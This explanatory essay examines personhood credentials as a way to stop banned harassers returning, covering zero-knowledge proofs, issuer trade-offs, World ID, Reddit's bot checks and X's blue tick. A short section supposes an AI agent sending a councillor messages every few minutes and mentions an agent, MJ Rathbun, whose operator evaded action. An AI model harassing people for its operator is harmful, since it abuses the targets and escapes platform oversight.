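1. **Enrolment.** The issuer might be a government, a charity or a company. It checks that the applicant is a person and has not already had a credential from it. It can use an identity document, a body measurement such as an iris scan, or the word of people already enrolled. The applicant's phone creates two matching keys, which are very long numbers. The issuer adds the public key to its list, and the private key stays with the applicant.
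2. **Presentation.** When the holder opens an account somewhere, the phone proves to the website that it has the private key for one of the public keys on the list. The website does not learn which one.
3. **A number for each site.** The phone combines the private key with the website's name, in a calculation that nobody can run backwards. The result is always the same for this person on this site, but different on every other site.
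4. **Ban.** The site stores that number with the account. If it bans the holder, it can refuse the same number in future, whatever email address, device or writing style comes with it.

The issuer can record that someone has used a particular passport to enrol without recording which key that person received. Even if the issuer and the website compared their files, they could not tell from the credential who had written a post.

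The second step depends on a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. One way to picture it is a circular corridor with one entrance and a locked door at the far side. Every enrolled person has a different code, and any of the codes opens the door. A visitor goes in and turns left or right while a guard looks away, and the guard then calls out which side to come back from. Anyone with a code can always obey, by going through the door if necessary. Someone without a code can obey only if they already went to that side, which happens half the time. After 20 rounds, their chance of having succeeded every time is less than one in a million. The guard never sees a code, so the visitor could be any enrolled person.

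Phones and websites use mathematical challenges instead of a corridor. The same proof can cover the third step, so a banned user can't send a made-up number.

One example in the paper is a harasser who keeps opening accounts to post a real photograph that will embarrass someone. A limit on accounts would help the target because the harasser would run out of them, while a label for AI-generated pictures would not help because the photograph is real.

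### What the operator has to find

At the first section's replacement cost *c* of $0.30, fifty messages from fifty throwaway accounts cost about $15. If the platform allows one account per credential, the operator also needs credentials from fifty people. If each person lends one for a hypothetical $20, the fifty messages cost about $1,015.

A harasser who uses only their own credential can't return after the first ban if the site accepts one issuer and allows one account per credential. They may be able to return if the site accepts several issuers, because each can give the same person a credential, or if it allows several accounts per credential.

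| Issuers accepted | Accounts per credential | Accounts one person can open | People needed for 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

A site that allows three accounts per credential must also decide whether to link them. If it does, it can ban all three at once. Adler and colleagues point out that a site could instead count the accounts without linking them. That would suit someone who wants to keep her support group separate from her work, but a harasser banned from one account would keep the other two.

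### Rented, stolen and lost credentials

Bots already send CAPTCHA puzzles to people who solve them for a fraction of a cent each. Adler and colleagues expect similar businesses, which they call authentication farms, wherever one credential can verify any number of accounts. Limiting the number of accounts per person makes this much harder, because each person can help only once or a few times per site, so their help is no longer a reusable resource in Douceur's terms.

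Adler and colleagues also think that people will be reluctant to sell their only credential, but the site-specific numbers weaken this safeguard by limiting what a seller loses. Someone who never uses X could open an account there, sell it to a harasser for a few dollars and accept the ban, while the credential still worked everywhere else. The platform can periodically ask the account holder to present the credential again, so that the buyer has to keep the seller available. The underground market for account registrations, which could adapt to credentials, was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022, according to one estimate cited in the paper.

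Theft of a credential shifts the penalty to the victim. If a thief uses a woman's credential to open an account on a site she has never joined, and the site bans that account, the ban applies to her number. She may discover it only when she tries to sign up.

An issuer that protects privacy by keeping no record of which credential belongs to whom can't tell which one to cancel when a user reports a loss or theft. If it issues a replacement without cancelling the old credential, one person can hold two, and a harasser could get another after every ban by reporting a lost phone. Keeping a record solves that problem but gives the issuer more personal data to protect.

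Short expiry dates partly solve the problem of lost and stolen credentials, since a stolen credential soon stops working and someone who has lost theirs can soon get a new one. But they can also shorten bans. If renewal produces a new private key, a banned person gets a new number that the site hasn't blocked and can come back. The issuer could keep the same key at renewal, but then a thief with a copy might be able to keep using it.

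Accepting several issuers means people don't depend on one institution, but it also lets someone enrolled with more than one issuer open extra accounts, as the table shows. A site can limit this by choosing issuers whose members don't overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately whether someone has already used it with another issuer.

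None of this helps if the issuer is dishonest. Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer could create fraudulent credentials for its own purposes. A government, for example, might create them for police who harass dissidents. A platform could refuse that government's credentials, but this would also exclude dissidents who have no others.

### When a real person uses an agent

A credential shows that a person opened the account, but not who writes the posts. Someone could pass the check, hand the account to an AI agent and let it write to the councillor every few minutes until the platform intervened. The platform could look for signs of automation, such as activity at all hours, or limit how many messages each credential can send to strangers. The credential would still limit the harasser to one account instead of fifty, which helps more against a pile-on than against persistent abuse by one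 person.

Adler and colleagues also propose that people use their credentials openly to vouch for agents. A platform could then tell that a real person was behind an agent, and that the same person was behind several agents. If the person ignored complaints, the platform could suspend their right to vouch for any agent.

This would have given GitHub a way to act against MJ Rathbun's operator, who could otherwise have opened another account for the agent. But Scott Shambaugh would not have learned who the operator was. As the paper acknowledges, a victim who wants to sue has to identify someone, and a personhood credential alone can't identify its holder.

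### World ID

The largest attempt to build such a system is World, formerly Worldcoin. A device called an Orb scans people's irises, and they receive a digital identifier on their phone. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that developed World. *Personhood credentials* has 32 authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI. The paper thanks a Tools for Humanity employee for his contributions but says it does not endorse World ID or any other system.

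Worldcoin announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. By April 2026, its Orbs had verified nearly 18 million people, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, less than 2% of the billion the company had hoped to reach. InternetUA suggests that people may not want to hand over biometric data, and they also have to go to an Orb in person. TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) reports that the company began laying off staff in June.

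World has kept expanding since then. In July its foundation raised $52 million by selling its cryptocurrency tokens (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). In October it made its identity app available in more than 150 countries, although the app's "Proof of Human" still requires an Orb (EconoTimes, 2026, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*). The same month it introduced tools for banks and for verifying AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

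Tinder, Zoom and DocuSign work with World ID. On Tinder, users verified by an Orb can display a badge on their profile. The badge may reassure a match, but it does little to stop a banned person from returning while people can still join without one. No large social network could easily require the credential yet. Even if all 18 million holders used one platform with a billion users, more than 98% of its users would lack the credential.

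The 18 million figure also measures enrolment, not safety. Tinder could test whether the badge reduces abuse by comparing complaints about verified and unverified accounts, but people who volunteer for an iris scan may have behaved better anyway. A fairer test would require the credential for new accounts in some places before others and compare the abuse users receive in each.

Several countries have temporarily banned World's operations or opened investigations over privacy and data security. Adler and colleagues note that some of the restrictions were later lifted. They also worry that tying a system to a cryptocurrency creates a financial relationship between the issuer and the holders. If people enrol mainly to receive tokens, many will have little use for the credential itself, and those people are the most likely to sell it.

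Governments could build on documents they already issue. British Columbia offers a credential similar to the one in the paper. Adler and colleagues also count the EU's Digital Identity Wallet, an app for official credentials, among the projects that aim to reveal as little as possible about their users. To enforce a ban, a wallet that can prove someone's age privately would also have to give each site a number that stayed the same for that person and that other sites could not match with their own.

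### Reddit's check for suspected bots

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that some accounts would have to show that a human was behind them (PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality heres how the platform fights back* (2026)). Most users will never have to do this. Reddit looks for accounts that seem automated, such as those that write too quickly, and may restrict any that fail the check, but it does not prohibit people from writing posts with AI (Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*).

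Reddit began with methods built into people's devices, such as Face ID and passkeys, which let someone sign in with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit was only considering World ID. Reddit regards government ID as a last resort, but some countries require it.

These methods protect privacy well because Reddit doesn't learn who the person is, but they also don't show whether the same person has returned. Reddit acknowledges that a passkey gives "no proof of individuality", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non human accounts weighs personhood verification methods*. A banned harasser who returns under a new name can touch the sensor and pass, and someone with fifty accounts can do this for each account. The check may be an obstacle to fully automated accounts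 because it requires a person to be present, but it isn't designed to stop ban evasion.

Reddit was removing about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day when it announced the policy, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026). A change in that number would not show whether the check worked, for the same reasons that Meta's removal counts are hard to interpret. More useful figures would be how many flagged accounts passed the check and how many of those Reddit later banned for abuse.

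### What X's blue tick established

X sells a blue tick that many users take as a sign that an account is genuine. Elon Musk said one reason for introducing paid subscriptions was to make it expensive to run many bots. A fee raises the cost of replacing a banned account, but the same person can pay it again. Limiting Grok's image requests to subscribers did not end the abuse either.

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, one of which concerned its blue tick. The Commission found that the tick deceived users and exposed them to scams and impersonation (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). The Act doesn't require platforms to verify users, but it prohibits them from suggesting that they have done so when they haven't (UKE, the Polish communications regulator, *European Commission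 imposes first fine under the DSA*, 2025).

X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the tick (Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). X has since asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X. The Commission says it has plenty of evidence and will defend the fine (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

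A misleading badge can be worse for a target of harassment than no badge. If an impostor copies Hui Bo's name and picture and buys a badge, the fake account looks more official than Hui's own account without one. A personhood credential would not show which account was Hui's, because it is designed not to reveal identity. But it would limit how many fake accounts one person could create and make a ban for impersonation harder to evade.

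### Exclusion and surveillance

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to *Personhood credentials*, and many refugees would struggle to get or keep a credential that depended on one. An iris scan works for nearly everyone who can reach a scanner and is willing to use it. Adler and colleagues reply that a credential could also help people whom existing checks exclude. About 3.3 billion people have no digital identity for online transactions, and some of them might find it easier to have a scan or get a neighbour to vouch for them than to provide a passport.

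The privacy design is much better than that of South Korea's real-name law. Thieves who broke into a credential issuer might learn who had enrolled, but not what those people had posted. However, the design protects only the credential, so a website can still recognise someone's browser, and a dishonest site could ask users to "renew" their credential by uploading a picture of their passport. Few people can check the cryptography, so someone who fears the police may stay silent even if the system is sound.

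Issuers would also gain power over who can speak. A hostile government could deny credentials to its critics or keep out equipment that another issuer needs. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits and a choice of issuers. Having a choice protects people only if websites accept the alternatives, but each additional issuer they accept lets an operator obtain another credential per person.

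### When the banned person did nothing wrong

Limiting each person to one credential would stop banned harassers from returning, but it would also make mistaken bans harder to escape. At present, someone wrongly banned can open another account, which may break the rules but is often the only remedy left. Under the limit, Camille Hanson could not have started again after Meta rejected her appeal, and Athenia Rodney might have been shut out for what hackers did with her account.

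Mass reporting would become more dangerous too. If attackers got the councillor banned, she would lose access to the whole platform, not just one account. Adler and colleagues recognise that stronger enforcement could hurt people who broke a rule by accident, and recommend that users be able to find and understand the rules beforehand. Knowing the rules would not have helped Hanson or Rodney, who needed a competent appeal.

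A platform could give most bans an end date and delete the blocked number when the ban expires. It could also require a person to review the case before it blocks a credential, even if software can suspend the account immediately. Users can appeal anonymously, because presenting the same credential again produces the same number, which shows that the banned account was theirs.

### Letting the recipient decide

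Many of these objections are weaker if the credential is optional. Everyone can then join and post, while each user decides whether to accept messages from unverified accounts. Britain's Online Safety Act provides for the largest platforms to offer adults optional identity verification and to let users filter out unverified accounts. Adler and colleagues suggest much the same for personhood credentials.

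Suppose the councillor receives 500 messages in an hour, 495 of them from sockpuppets without credentials. Two of the five genuine constituents have a credential. With the filter on, she sees those two messages, and the other three go to a separate folder with the abuse. If her inbox had instead been capped at ten messages chosen at random, almost all of them would have been abuse. The filter can't stop the sockpuppets from publishing lies about her where her neighbours will read them, or stop a verified person from sending her abuse.

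Optional checks may become compulsory in practice. Adler and colleagues cite a result from economics that if it is easy to prove something good about yourself, people start to assume the worst of anyone who doesn't. They apply this to AI agents, where the effect may be welcome, but they also expect people to discount the opinions of anyone without credentials. A constituent who had no passport, or was afraid to use it, could write to the councillor as before and never get an answer.

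Credentials could also make blocking more effective. If the sender who returned to the councillor under a new account had used the same credential for both accounts, the platform could have applied her block to the second one automatically, without her having to persuade a reviewer. The sender would have stayed on the platform, so a mistaken block would only have stopped him from contacting her.
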